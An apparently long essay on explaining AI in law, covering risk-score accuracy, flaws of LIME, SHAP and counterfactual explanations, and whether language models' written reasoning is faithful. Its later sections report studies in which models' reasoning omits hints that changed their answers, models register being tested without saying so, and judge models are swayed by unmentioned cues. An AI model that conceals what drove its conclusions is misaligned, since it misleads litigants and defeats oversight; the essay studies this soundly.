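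Two predictors can be about equally accurate overall and still make different predictions for almost a third of defendants. Dartmouth College's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018) reports that the crowd and COMPAS agreed on only 69.2% of 1,000 defendants, which leaves 308 on whom they disagreed. Judging by their overall accuracy, the crowd was right about 163 of those people and COMPAS about 145. A county that replaced COMPAS with a rule list might therefore see no change in overall accuracy, but many individuals could get a different prediction. If the list were published, a lawyer could at least see which fact made the difference.

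### The case for complexity

Critics of Rudin can first point out that every method in these studies was wrong about roughly a third of the people in Broward County. In Angelino and colleagues' data, 46% of people reoffended, so predicting that nobody would reoffend is right 54% of the time, and the best tools improve on that by only about 12 points. Angelino and colleagues accept that current justice data do not support highly accurate predictions. With so little signal in the data, a complex model can gain almost nothing over a simple one, so a tie on recidivism is weak evidence about how the two compare on other tasks.

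The ties between readable and black-box models are also less exact than they look. In the rule-list study, accuracy varied by nearly two percentage points between one tenth of the data and another, so a real difference of one point could easily go unnoticed. COMPAS has assessed more than a million people, and at that scale one point means at least 10,000 more wrong predictions. The readable model could also be the more accurate one. A vendor that charges for a black box should be able to show which model is more accurate.

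A third objection is that counting right and wrong answers ignores how courts use risk scores. A judge often wants to know whether the risk is 20% or 45%, and a rule list only gives a yes or a no. *Can nonexperts really emulate statistical learning methods?* (Bansak, 2019) reanalysed Dressel and Farid's data to see whether predicted probabilities matched what happened. Boosted trees seemed to give the most reliable probabilities, slightly ahead of logistic regression, and both did much better than the crowd. This favours complex models, but only slightly, and a points table can also report a percentage for each total.

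Short models lose more accuracy when a court has richer information. Lin and colleagues had ten additional facts about some offenders, such as their education, work and drug use. Adding these facts improved how well their regression ranked offenders by risk of reoffending, but barely changed the share of yes-or-no predictions it got right. In one set of cases, the half that the fuller model rated riskiest included 80% of the people who reoffended. A two-line formula would have to ignore most of that information. A regression with fifteen inputs can use it and can still be published, but it has well over the seven or so items that Rudin thinks people can hold in mind at once.

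Readable models also take more work to build. Finding the best short list is a much harder computing problem than training a black box, and someone who knows the field has to decide what the variables should be. Rudin admits that many organisations have nobody who can do this. She thinks the effort is worthwhile when a mistake could put someone in prison for years. That seems right for a tool that a whole state will use, but it is less obvious for a small agency with a few hundred cases.

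### When the input is text

Rudin limits her claim about simple models to data with meaningful variables, but most legal work starts with documents. A model that gives each word a published weight and adds up the weights would be readable, and it may be enough to separate tax cases from divorces. But it could not work out who breached a lease, because "the landlord failed to notify the tenant" and "the tenant failed to notify the landlord" contain the same words and would get the same score. A language model can tell the two sentences apart because it takes account of word order and context.

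If someone first turned the documents into a table, with columns such as "tenant gave notice" and "rent was overdue", a short set of rules might predict the result quite well. But the difficult part is deciding whether an ambiguous letter counts as notice, and a person or a language model has to do that before the readable model can be used. If a language model fills in the table, a lawyer can check each entry against the documents and work through the rules by hand. This approach would suit a legal test with a few fixed elements better than a question such as whether someone acted reasonably, where the relevant facts are hard to list in advance.

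For drafting and research, no simple model can be compared with language models, because none can do the work. A points table cannot write a contract or answer a question about case law, so a firm that insisted on a model its lawyers could follow from input to output would have to do these tasks without AI.

For complex inputs such as images, Rudin changes what counts as interpretable. She accepts that deep learning greatly improved image recognition, and that a short list of pixels would explain nothing. Her group built neural networks that compare parts of a new picture with parts of pictures from their training data. Such a network might classify a bird as a clay-coloured sparrow because its head and throat resemble those of earlier sparrows. Rudin reports that these networks were about as accurate as the ones they were derived from. Lawyers would find the approach familiar, since they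 constantly argue that one case resembles another. But they still could not follow how the network measures resemblance, which is usually the point in dispute in a legal argument.

Rudin says she has never found a high-stakes problem that needed a complete black box, but her claim depends on letting each field define interpretability broadly. The strict definition of a glass box that she and Garrett want for criminal cases would exclude both a network that compares images of sparrows and a language model that scores the relevance of each word it reads. Under that definition, the evidence that readable models are just as accurate is strong only where a short table of facts is enough to make the prediction.

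### What to require for each task

Rudin suggests two rules a legislature could adopt. The stricter one would forbid black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable model performs equally well. The milder one would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

The stricter rule suits ordinary risk scores for bail, sentencing and parole. Several research groups have found that short or fairly short formulas predict about as well as anything else, so courts would lose little or no accuracy under Garrett and Rudin's presumption. A vendor could still try to prove with the county's own records that its product was better.

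For rare crimes, a vendor might succeed, as the result on fatal violence suggests. But a judge has good reason not to detain anyone on either model's prediction of fatal violence. Among 1,000 released prisoners, about seven would be arrested for it. Zeng and colleagues' points table would flag about four of them, along with some 350 others. Boosting ranked people better, but an AUC of 0.70 is far too low to pick out seven people in a thousand without many false alarms.

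Complexity is easier to justify in forensic software. In *Pickett*, TrueAllele got a result where ordinary DNA analysis had failed. If that result was sound, a rule that allowed only methods a juror could follow would have excluded valid evidence.

The milder rule would be useful for software that sorts legal documents or predicts rulings from them, because a simple model is easy to run on the same files. A court could then see how much accuracy the language model adds and decide whether the gain is worth the loss of readability. Neither rule helps much with drafting and research tools, so a court that wants them has to rely on explanations, on checking the text itself, or on testing.

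## Can an explanation added to an opaque model be relied on?

A court that uses an opaque model can attach a separate program to explain individual outputs. The best-known methods are LIME and SHAP, which produce feature attributions, and counterfactual explanation. All three work from outside the model by changing the facts of a case, running the model again and recording what happens to the output.

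Suppose a neural network estimates the risk that a person will be arrested again, and only two facts affect its estimate.

| | No charge pending | Charge pending |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 23 or over | 10% | 30% |
| Aged 22 or under | 20% | 60% |

The 21-year-old with a pending charge gets 60%. People use these methods because nobody could write out such a table for a real network with dozens of inputs.

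### LIME

LIME fits a simple formula around one case. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, describe the procedure, which comes down to four steps:

1. Make many altered copies of the case.
2. Run each copy through the model and record the output.
3. Concentrate on the copies that most resemble the original.
4. Fit a weighted sum of the facts to those outputs, and report the weights.

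If LIME counts all four combinations in the table equally, the best-fitting formula starts at 5% and adds 30 percentage points for a pending charge and 20 for being 22 or under. That puts the young man at 55%, five points too low. If the operator keeps only copies that differ from him in at most one fact, the formula adds 40 points for the charge and 30 for his age. This formula gives the correct 60% for him, but it gives an older man with no pending charge a risk of −10%.

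Both sets of weights are proper LIME results. A litigant can learn from either set that the charge and his age both raised the estimate in cases like his. But the sizes of the weights depend on how wide a neighbourhood the operator chose around his case, and the formula may be meaningless for anyone outside that neighbourhood.

### SHAP

SHAP uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. The rule considers every order in which the members could join the team, one at a time, and gives each member the average of what they add. In SHAP, the members are the facts about a person, and the winnings are the difference between that person's result and the average result for a reference group.

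Suppose everyone in the reference group is 23 or over with no charge pending, so the starting point is 10%.

| Order | Charge adds | Age adds |
|---|---|---|
| Charge first | 30 − 10 = 20 | 60 − 30 = 30 |
| Age first | 60 − 20 = 40 | 20 − 10 = 10 |
| **Average** | **30** | **20** |

The two shares add up to 50 points, the full gap between 10% and 60%. But they don't measure how much the estimate would change if a fact were different. Without the pending charge, the young man's estimate would fall by 40 points, to 20%, although SHAP attributes only 30 points to the charge.

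The reason is that the two facts reinforce each other. Separately, the charge adds 20 points and youth adds 10, which would bring him to 40%. The other 20 points appear only when both facts are present, and nothing in the network assigns them to either one. SHAP splits them equally, while the narrower version of LIME counts them twice, once for each fact. The PSA avoids the problem because it only adds the points for each fact.

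The reference group matters just as much. If it consisted of defendants aged 22 or under with no charge pending, the starting point would be 20%. The charge would then account for all 40 remaining points and his age for none, even though the network and the defendant have not changed. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) gives a similar example, in which changing the reference group moves almost all of the attribution from one input to another. A defendant who receives a SHAP chart should therefore ask which reference group the software used.

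Exact calculation also gets expensive. Seven facts can join in 5,040 different orders, so for many models the software has to estimate the shares.

### Counterfactuals

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed counterfactual explanations for automated decisions in a 2018 article. To produce one, software searches for the smallest change to the facts that would reverse the decision. According to *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues, 2024), the aim was to give people advice they could act on while keeping the model's exact workings secret.

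Suppose the court treats any estimate above 50% as high risk. The young man would have avoided that label if he had had no charge pending (an estimate of 20%) or if he had been 23 (30%). Deciding which change is smaller means comparing two years of age with a criminal charge, and because there is no natural unit for that, the operator has to pick one.

Each counterfactual is true of the model, and a person can understand it without knowing statistics. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) suggests that this form of explanation escapes some of the usual criticisms of a right to explanation. But its usefulness depends on which counterfactual the litigant gets. If a clerk recorded the pending charge by mistake, the first counterfactual shows the litigant that the mistake changed the result, while the second does not help him.

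### One person, many explanations

Bordt and colleagues show that explanation methods can disagree widely on ordinary data. They applied four methods to the same person, using a model with twelve inputs. A version of SHAP assigned a large share of the importance to the first input, while a method based on counterfactuals (changes to the inputs that would change the model's decision) assigned the largest share to the ninth. On a German credit dataset with 20 facts about each applicant, a common black-box model had more than 100 different counterfactuals for every applicant.

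Explanations also vary between models that make the same predictions. On a diabetes dataset, a linear regression and a random forest agreed on 94% of predictions, yet SHAP gave different explanations for the two models even for a patient on whom they agreed. In the credit data, fewer than half of one applicant's counterfactuals for a boosted-tree model also worked for a logistic regression. A vendor that updates its model could therefore change the explanation a defendant receives without changing his result.

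Some methods can explain the same model's decision differently each time they are run, because they sample altered cases at random. A litigant who asked for a LIME explanation twice could receive two different lists of weights.

Bordt and colleagues conclude that a complicated black box generally has no unique true reason for a decision. The leftover 20 points in the example illustrate this. Still, each SHAP result above is a correct answer to a specific question, such as why this man's estimate is higher than an older man's. A provider could remove part of the ambiguity by stating the question.

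An attribution can be precise even when the model it describes is useless. Bordt and colleagues trained one classifier on real breast cancer data, reaching 96% accuracy, and another of the same kind on random labels. The two classifiers' SHAP charts were hard to tell apart. Legal data can contain bad labels too. Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026), in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, checked an older collection of European Court of Human Rights cases that researchers had used to train outcome predictors. Of the 3,549 training cases labelled as showing no violation, only 652 were labelled correctly. Most of the others were complaints the Court had found inadmissible. An attribution could correctly identify which words influenced a model trained on those labels without giving the reader any hint that the labels were wrong.

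### When the other side chooses the explanation

Engineers debugging their own model want the most revealing explanation they can get, and comparing several helps them. Bordt and colleagues call this a cooperative setting. They contrast it with adversarial settings, such as loan refusals, bail and sentencing, in which the recipient of an explanation may use it against the provider.

In an adversarial setting, the provider can choose the explanation method, its settings, the reference group and even the model, as long as the predictions remain accurate. Each choice can be defensible, so a provider could pick the explanation that is hardest to contest without stating anything false. Researchers have also shown that people can deliberately produce misleading explanations. But this freedom to choose is harder to police than deliberate deception, because an expert reviewing the choices would often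 have no standard to judge them by.

Repeated dealings can keep people honest, since a doctor or adviser who gives false explanations will eventually lose patients or clients. Bordt and colleagues point out that this pressure is weak when someone receives a single explanation and never deals with the provider again, as is the case for most defendants.

The argument only partly applies to courts. A judge has no stake in defending a vendor's product and could appoint a neutral expert to choose the explanation method and the reference group. But courts usually depend on the vendor or the agency that runs the tool, and both have reasons to protect it, as do prosecutors who rely on a high score.

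If an outside examiner is allowed to run the model, Bordt and colleagues think it makes more sense to ignore the provider's explanations and test the model directly than to check whether those explanations match its behaviour.

### An error nearby

Even an accurate explanation may not give a person grounds for reversing a decision. Many legal writers, including Selbst and Barocas, have suggested that people can find errors by comparing an explanation with common sense. Suppose LIME shows a loan applicant that asking for more money would have raised her chance of approval. That looks like a fault in the model, and she would want to use it to challenge the decision.

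LIME's formula describes a neighbourhood of altered versions of a person's case. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that an absurd weight in that formula establishes at most that the model gets the probability wrong for some case in the neighbourhood, so the model may still be right about the person's actual case.

Counterfactuals have a similar weakness. Suppose a defendant learns that the model would not have labelled a nearly identical person high risk, and the two deserve the same treatment. One of the results must be wrong, but it could be the other person's. Almost every predictive model makes some errors, so finding one near this case does little to show that this decision should change. The judgment that two similar people deserve the same treatment can also be mistaken. A lender may properly refuse a 17-year-old and accept an otherwise identical 18-year-old, because the law treats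 them differently.

The formal results cover LIME, counterfactuals and Anchors, a method that searches for a short rule under which the model's decision almost never changes. Freiesleben and colleagues expect other explanation methods to fall short too, and propose three kinds of evidence that could justify a reversal.

Equally good models can disagree about the same defendant. Suppose developers could have built 100 models with the same data and standards, and 70 would label a defendant high risk while 30 would not. Whichever label is right, at least 30 of the models are wrong about him, so a model picked at random has at least a 30% chance of being wrong. This number measures the Rashomon effect for one person. It gives the court a reason to re-examine the label, though it doesn't show which label is right. Because risk data contain so little signal, a great many defendants might be able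 to produce such a number.

The second is a wrong fact that changed the result. To find one, people need to know which data the model used and be able to rerun the model with corrected values. The third is information the model never considered. A student flagged by cheating-detection software could produce her drafts, and a defendant could show that he has a new job. Courts already hear this sort of evidence, so it would be the easiest of the three to accommodate.

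Freiesleben and colleagues say the GDPR arguably already entitles people to all three, because it lets them contest automated decisions and express their point of view. They say a company that offers only standard explanations has not made an adequate effort to comply. The CJEU was more lenient about counterfactuals in the Austrian phone case, but a lawyer could cite these proofs to argue that a counterfactual chosen by the company does not help people contest decisions.

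### Scoring the methods against the law

Fresz and colleagues compared explanation methods with the needs of several areas of European law. They list 17 properties that a legal rule might require, such as faithfulness to the model, brevity, and an estimate of how likely the explanation is to be correct. Different areas need different properties. A company director who relies on a model has to check whether a particular recommendation is plausible, while product safety law concerns how the whole model behaves. Fresz and colleagues conclude that current methods do not fully meet the needs of any area they studied, and are weakest on faithfulness and confidence estimates. Using several methods can help, because agreement between them suggests that they are right, but there is no established way to choose between them when they disagree.

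Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, are more willing to say which methods do best. They rated ten methods from 1 to 5 on each property, weighted the ratings by what they think each article of the AI Act requires, and scaled the result to between 0 and 1. The table gives their ratings for three methods on the properties they consider relevant to Article 86, the right to an explanation of an individual decision. The totals for LIME and for DiCE, a program that generates counterfactuals, follow from their formula.

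| | SHAP | DiCE | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Includes only inputs that mattered | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Leaves out no input that mattered | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Gives similar answers for similar cases | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Hard to manipulate (half weight) | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Short | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| **Article 86 score** | **0.80** | **0.67** | **0.40** |

SHAP ranked first for every article examined. LIME scored 0.40, the lowest of the nine methods that can explain individual decisions, which is a reason for caution when buying a tool that relies on it.

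The numbers are less exact than they look. Sovrano and colleagues asked ChatGPT for first estimates, then changed every one after reading the research. They found that moderate changes to the legal weights left the ranking intact, but this does not test the ratings themselves. SHAP's top ratings for faithfulness assume exact calculation and don't settle which reference group to use. Sovrano and colleagues say that a high score does not prove legal compliance.

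Fresz, Dubovitskaya and Huber have since reviewed the research that tries to connect law with explanation methods and found that most of it fails, according to SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), an online essay on automated refusals.

### What lawyers make of the output

*The explanation dialogues* (State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2025) notes that researchers know little about what legal experts expect from these explanations. Namazov and colleagues provide some direct evidence. They trained a language model to predict whether the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation, then used two methods, MaRC and ISR, to highlight the passages behind its predictions. A legal expert read only the highlighted passages from ten cases about fair trials or private life. For each case, the expert judged whether the passages supported a finding of violation and whether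 they were enough to reach that finding.

ISR's passages failed on both counts in nine of the ten cases, and MaRC's in seven. Many were fragments such as "stated that, based" or parts of dates. A second lawyer had selected passages from the same cases by hand, mostly whole paragraphs that told the story in order. The expert found these far more adequate, although they contained less text in total than MaRC's.

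MaRC did well on the usual tests of faithfulness. Removing the passages it highlighted lowered the model's confidence much more than removing random ones. So the model may have relied on fragments of text, in which case the highlighting exposed a bad way of predicting cases and a lawyer could attack the prediction. Or MaRC may have cut useful sentences into pieces, in which case the lawyer would have learned nothing. It is hard to tell which, because different measures of faithfulness ranked MaRC and the other method differently. The study is small, with one expert judging ten cases, but the failures were obvious.

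Some lawyers would not be satisfied even with cleaner explanations. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, considers a loan applicant who learns that her age, 55, contributed 40% to the refusal. She cannot tell from this figure whether the lender was allowed to count her age. Górski calls this kind of compliance a "regulatory fiction" and wants the right to explanation to include a legal justification. The argument draws on EU law and experience of building explainable systems. *An Uninterpretable Right* similarly describes explanation rights as a misleading response to a mismatch between legal and machine reasoning.

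A justification would help the applicant, but it could not replace the attribution. Without the attribution, she might never find out that her age counted, and the lender could justify the refusal on other grounds.

### Catching a forbidden or mistaken input

Górski accepts that an explanation can give someone an argument in court by revealing that a model discriminates by age. This is the strongest case for approximate explanations, because a loan applicant doesn't need to know whether her age contributed 40% or 25% to the decision if the law forbids the lender to use it at all.

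A method that imitates a model can attribute a result to an input the model never used, as in Rudin's example about race, so an attribution alone is not proof. But a lawyer can use it to choose which fact to test. If she can run the model, she can change only that fact and see whether the result changes. Because this tests the model itself rather than an approximation, a different result shows that the model used that fact. For example, rerunning COMPAS on Loomis's answers with only his sex changed would have shown how much it affected his score, though not why.

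The same test works for mistakes, such as a charge a clerk recorded in error. Freiesleben and colleagues ask for only a limited number of relevant queries, so a vendor would have less reason to object that outsiders could use them to copy its product. A court could also add a protective order like the one in *Pickett*.

This test is itself a counterfactual, but the defence chooses which fact to change, whereas the provider chooses in the kind that Bordt and colleagues criticise.

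Problems that nobody suspects are much harder to find. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) built models that relied on misleading signals planted in the training data, then tested whether three types of explanation could reveal this to someone who did not know what to look for. They concluded that the explanations may fail to do so, so an explanation that shows no problem is weak evidence that the model has none.

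Górski warns that a forbidden characteristic such as race or sex can also affect a result through seemingly neutral data that stands in for it. If a model has no input for race, nobody can change a defendant's race and run it again, and an attribution may show only that his postcode affected the result. Finding out whether the postcode is standing in for race requires comparing the model's results across many people.

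## Are the reasons a language model writes good enough for law?

Unlike a risk score, a language model can write its own explanation. If asked whether a court should detain the 21-year-old from the PSA example, it might reply that he has a charge pending and an earlier conviction, but that neither offence was violent and he has never missed a court date, so the court should release him. This reads like a short ruling, and the prosecutor or the defence could answer it point by point, which they couldn't do with a SHAP chart.

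But the way the model works doesn't guarantee that those points produced the recommendation. Many recent models write out reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. It looks like a record of how the model reached its answer, and researchers have tested whether it is one.

### Planting a hint

The most common test gives the model a reason to change its answer and checks whether the chain of thought mentions it:

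1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again, adding a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
3. Keep the cases where the model switched to the hinted option, since the hint probably caused the switch.
4. Check whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran this test in 2025 with six kinds of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in only 25% of the cases where it had changed the answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The unfaithful chains of thought tended to be longer than the faithful ones, so detail is not a reliable sign of faithfulness.

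Young repeated the test on 12 models with public weights, using 498 exam questions. Hints written into the questions changed 10,276 answers, and the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for the worst model to 89.9% for the best, and model size explained very little of the difference. The rate also depended heavily on the kind of hint.

| What the hint said | Acknowledged when it changed the answer |
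|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| An expert professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| A data tag lists this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone took this answer from the answer key without permission | 79.4% |

These rates depend on what counts as acknowledging a hint. Young's main figures come from Claude Sonnet 4, which judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A second method, which first searched for telltale phrases, put the rate for the professor hint at 97.3% instead of 53.9%. Apparently the models nearly always mentioned the professor but often presented the answer as their own conclusion. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's study, against 39% in Anthropic's. Young suggests that the rates differ because his hints were more explicit, his definition of acknowledgement was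 broader, and the model may have changed in the meantime. A court therefore can't look up a single faithfulness rate for a model before buying it.

Another of Young's results matters more for litigants, who would normally read only a model's final answer. By a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the chains of thought mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93% of its chains of thought and in none of its final answers. A court that gave the parties only the final answer could be withholding the most informative part of the model's output.

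Legal files contain many cues similar to the wrong answers planted in artificial exam questions. A model reviewing a decision sees what the first judge decided, and a model checking its own draft sees its earlier work, which resembles the hint that Young's models acknowledged least. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) also found unfaithful reasoning without planting any hints. One sign is a model giving the same answer to two contradictory questions, with a different line of reasoning for each. Models trained to reason at length did better but were not entirely faithful.

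### Swapping the law

Legal reasoning can be tested more directly, because it names the rule that is supposed to decide the case. If the rule matters, replacing it with another should sometimes change the result. Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026) tried this in *Cited but Not Consulted* on seven models with public weights, all fairly small by current standards.

The researchers illustrate the method with an example in which prison staff read a detainee's medical letters without consent. They ask a model whether this violates Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. Then, keeping the facts the same, they ask about Article 3, which prohibits torture and inhuman treatment. A model that applies the article it is asked about should probably find a violation of Article 8 but not of Article 3.

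The models named the correct authority in 66.7% to 100% of their answers, depending on the model and the task. Swapping the authority changed their verdicts much less often. It changed 30% to 76.7% of verdicts on human rights and US Supreme Court cases, and 43.3% to 50% on confidentiality agreements, where the researchers swapped one contractual obligation for another.

These figures may make the models look worse than they are. If the facts violate neither of two articles, a careful lawyer would also give the same answer for both. Sadhu and colleagues therefore looked separately at cases where the correct answers differ. The confidentiality agreements had 12 such cases per model, and the models changed their verdict in six to eight of them.

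Even that result doesn't show that the models ignored the obligation, because ordinary mistakes could explain all of it. Suppose a model considers each obligation properly but gets only 70% of these questions right, and its mistakes on the two questions are unrelated. It would get both right in 49% of cases and both wrong in 9%, so its verdict would change in 58%, or about seven cases out of 12. The models' accuracy on the contract questions ranged from 57.7% to 76.7%. By the same calculation, their verdicts would change in 51% to 64% of cases.

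There is also some evidence that the authority did influence the verdicts. In the human rights cases, swapping the article changed between 31% and 58.6% of verdicts, while rewording the question but keeping its meaning changed between 13.8% and 23.3%.

In another task, the models chose which of five statements correctly described a precedent's ruling. The researchers replaced the precedent's name with "Doe v. Roe" and left the surrounding text alone. At most 21.7% of answers changed. A good lawyer would probably have kept the same answer, because the text still showed what the case was about. Sadhu and colleagues accept that the name may have been redundant.

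The firmest conclusion is that a correct citation is very weak evidence of what the verdict depended on. The models named the right authority almost regardless of whether it affected the verdict.

Some researchers try to make a model's reasoning checkable by having it translate a contract into formal logic, from which a separate program, called a solver, draws conclusions. *Know Your Limits* (2026) tested versions of this approach on real confidentiality agreements with five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6. Adding structure improved accuracy, but the models also introduced assumptions that the contracts did not state, and some gave a plausible answer without running the solver. A solver can guarantee that a conclusion follows from the translation, but a lawyer still has to compare the translation with the contract.

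### Reading a model's internal activity

If the written reasoning is unreliable, researchers can try to look inside the network. Each time a model processes a word, it computes lists of numbers called activations, which carry information about what it is doing. Anthropic's interpretability team spent years trying to explain such networks completely. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now focuses on work likely to help with safety within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team announced a similar move away from complete explanation a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

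Anthropic made this change partly because written reasoning may be getting less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A more capable model could therefore write better legal reasons while leaving out more of what led to its conclusion.

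The most relevant new tool for lawyers translates activations into ordinary language. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of the model under study to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from those words alone. If the reconstruction is close to the original, the description must have carried much of the activation's information.

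Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, its researchers used this method to find cases where the model's activations indicated that it was being tested but its written output didn't mention it. The descriptions also revealed user traits that a model could infer from context, such as gender or occupation. In a bail case, the method might show that a model had inferred a defendant's ethnicity from his name, even if its written reasons never mentioned ethnicity.

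This would be a reason to investigate but not proof of discrimination, because a model can register a fact without using it. The descriptions may also be wrong, since training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly reward faithfulness. Lindsey's team uses such tools in monitoring but does not consider them reliable enough to be a main safeguard.

Another obstacle is that the method needs the model's activations, which a court or law firm cannot see if it uses a commercial model over the internet. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released their code and trained versions for popular open models, so a defence expert could try the method on a court tool built on one of those models. For other tools, the expert would need the vendor's cooperation or a disclosure order.

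### Discovery and justification

Some legal writers think that all this research addresses the wrong question. Górski relies on a distinction from the philosophy of science between how someone reaches a conclusion (the context of discovery) and how they defend it (the context of justification). A chemist may get an idea from a dream, but other chemists will still judge it by the experiments. Legal realists similarly distinguished what moves a judge, which may include intuition and bias, from the reasons given in the judgment.

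On this view, faithfulness concerns discovery, while law is mainly concerned with justification. Górski calls the alternative "justifiable AI", which would give the affected person the facts of the case, the legal and contractual provisions that apply, and a logical argument connecting them that the person or a supervisory body could check. He compares a bank that uses a credit score to a judge who hears an expert witness. Even if Polish judges rarely depart from expert opinions, they cannot justify a ruling just by saying that an expert decided the matter. A bank should likewise have to defend its refusal in its own words.

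This argument applies better to language models than to scores, because a court that relies on a score still has to explain it. If a model writes that a tenant gave notice on 3 March and that the lease required notice by 1 March, a reader can check both statements against the letter and the lease. If both are correct, the notice was late, regardless of how the model reached that conclusion.

Górski thinks language models could write justifications of this kind, using the case file and the output of a tool such as SHAP. But he warns that a model may produce a convincing text that contains false statements, so he suggests adding a layer of logical rules in which experts set out how to decide common cases. He and his colleagues are still working on this. A model that is given a refusal and then writes reasons for it is also arguing for a fixed conclusion, as an advocate does. Its text could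 show that the refusal is defensible, but not that anyone weighed the case for approval.

### Arguing from factors

The idea that a legal computer program should produce arguments is much older than language models. In the 1980s Kevin Ashley and Edwina Rissland developed HYPO, a program that argued about American trade secret cases by comparing them with precedents. In the 1990s Ashley and Vincent Aleven built CATO, which taught law students to argue in the same way. CATO described each case by its factors, which are typical facts that favour one side or the other.

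In an invented example in the style of those programs, a company sues a rival for using its secret formula, and there are two precedents.

| Factor | Favours | Present case | Case A (owner won) | Case B (rival won) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rival signed a confidentiality agreement | Owner | Yes | Yes | No |
| The owner restricted access to the formula | Owner | No | Yes | No |
| The owner revealed the formula in negotiations | Rival | Yes | Yes | Yes |
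| Anyone could work out the formula from the product | Rival | Yes | No | Yes |

The argument has three steps:

1. The owner cites Case A. There too the owner revealed the secret in negotiations, but the rival had signed an agreement, and the owner won.
2. The rival distinguishes Case A, because that owner also restricted access and nobody could work out the secret from the product. The rival then cites Case B, where the secret was easy to work out and the rival won.
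3. The owner distinguishes Case B, because nobody there had signed an agreement.

CATO also encoded how factors relate to broader legal issues, so it could suggest another reply for the owner. A confidentiality agreement and restricted access both help protect a secret, so the missing restrictions matter less when there is an agreement.

A lawyer can check each step against the table. The program also doesn't present the precedents as settling the case, which is an advantage over a bare prediction that the owner has a 60% chance of winning.

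*Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (Prajescu and Confalonieri, 2025) argues that computer models of argument are the best basis for explaining legal AI. Legal rules have exceptions, people dispute how they apply, and choosing between them involves values. Models of argument can represent a rule, the exception to it, and the reason one prevails, which a list of feature weights leaves out.

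One method they describe turns a precedent into three rules. Two are defeasible, meaning that they hold unless something overrides them, and each favours one side. The third says which of the two has priority. Case A would become:

- If the rival signed an agreement and the owner restricted access, the owner wins.
- If the owner revealed the secret in negotiations, the rival wins.
- When both rules apply, the first has priority.

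The first rule does not apply to the present case because the owner never restricted access, so Case A does not force a win for the owner. Case B does not force a win for the rival either, because it shows only that the two factors favouring the rival are enough when nothing favours the owner, and here the owner has a signed agreement. The rules therefore identify the choice that the precedents leave to the judge, which is whether those two factors outweigh the agreement.

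These methods have two main weaknesses. First, as with any readable model applied to documents, a person or a language model has to decide which factors are present, and that may be what the parties actually dispute. Second, an argument is faithful only if the program that produces it also produces the result. If a neural network predicts the winner and an argument program then defends the prediction, the argument is another post-hoc explanation. Prajescu and Confalonieri list testing in real courts as future work, so their case rests on how well argumentation fits legal reasoning and not yet on evidence that it helps litigants or judges.

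### Reasons for either side

The trade secret example also illustrates an objection to justifiable AI. HYPO could argue for the owner or for the rival, and a language model can do the same much more fluently. If the model can write a respectable judgment for either side, the quality of the judgment is not evidence that the right side won.

Persuasion can also affect a model asked to decide a case. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) studies how language models respond to legal arguments, including how much an advocate's skill affects which side they favour. A judge should respond to arguments, but a litigant should not lose because the other side could afford a more skilled advocate.

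A related objection is that a good justification can hide an unlawful ground. A model might lean towards detaining the young man because of his name, but cite only his pending charge and earlier conviction. The hint experiments show that models often leave out what changed their answer. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) found something similar with models used as "judges" to grade pairs of texts. Irrelevant cues, such as a text's source or date, often changed the grades, but the models rarely mentioned them. The paper tested models that are now old, such as GPT-4o.

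Defenders of justifiable AI can reply that human judges present the same problem, and the law deals with it through appeals. An appeal court can check the stated grounds of a ruling just as well when a model drafted it, and if those grounds hold, the litigant has received what the law entitles them to.

This reply works best where the law leaves little room for choice. If a lease required notice by 1 March and the tenant gave it on 3 March, a hidden bias can do little harm, because only one answer on that point will survive an appeal. The reply works much less well for bail and sentencing, where a judge could often justify several outcomes. An appeal court might accept either detention or release, so a hidden factor could decide which one the defendant gets without making the ruling wrong on its face. Faithfulness therefore matters most where the law gives the decision-maker the most discretion.

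Appeals courts also review one case at a time, so they may miss a bias that a model repeats across a whole state while giving adequate reasons in each case. But an examiner can rerun a model with the young man's name changed, which is impossible with a judge. The comparison with human judges supports relying on written justifications only if someone actually runs such tests.

### A judgment that cited a case nobody could find

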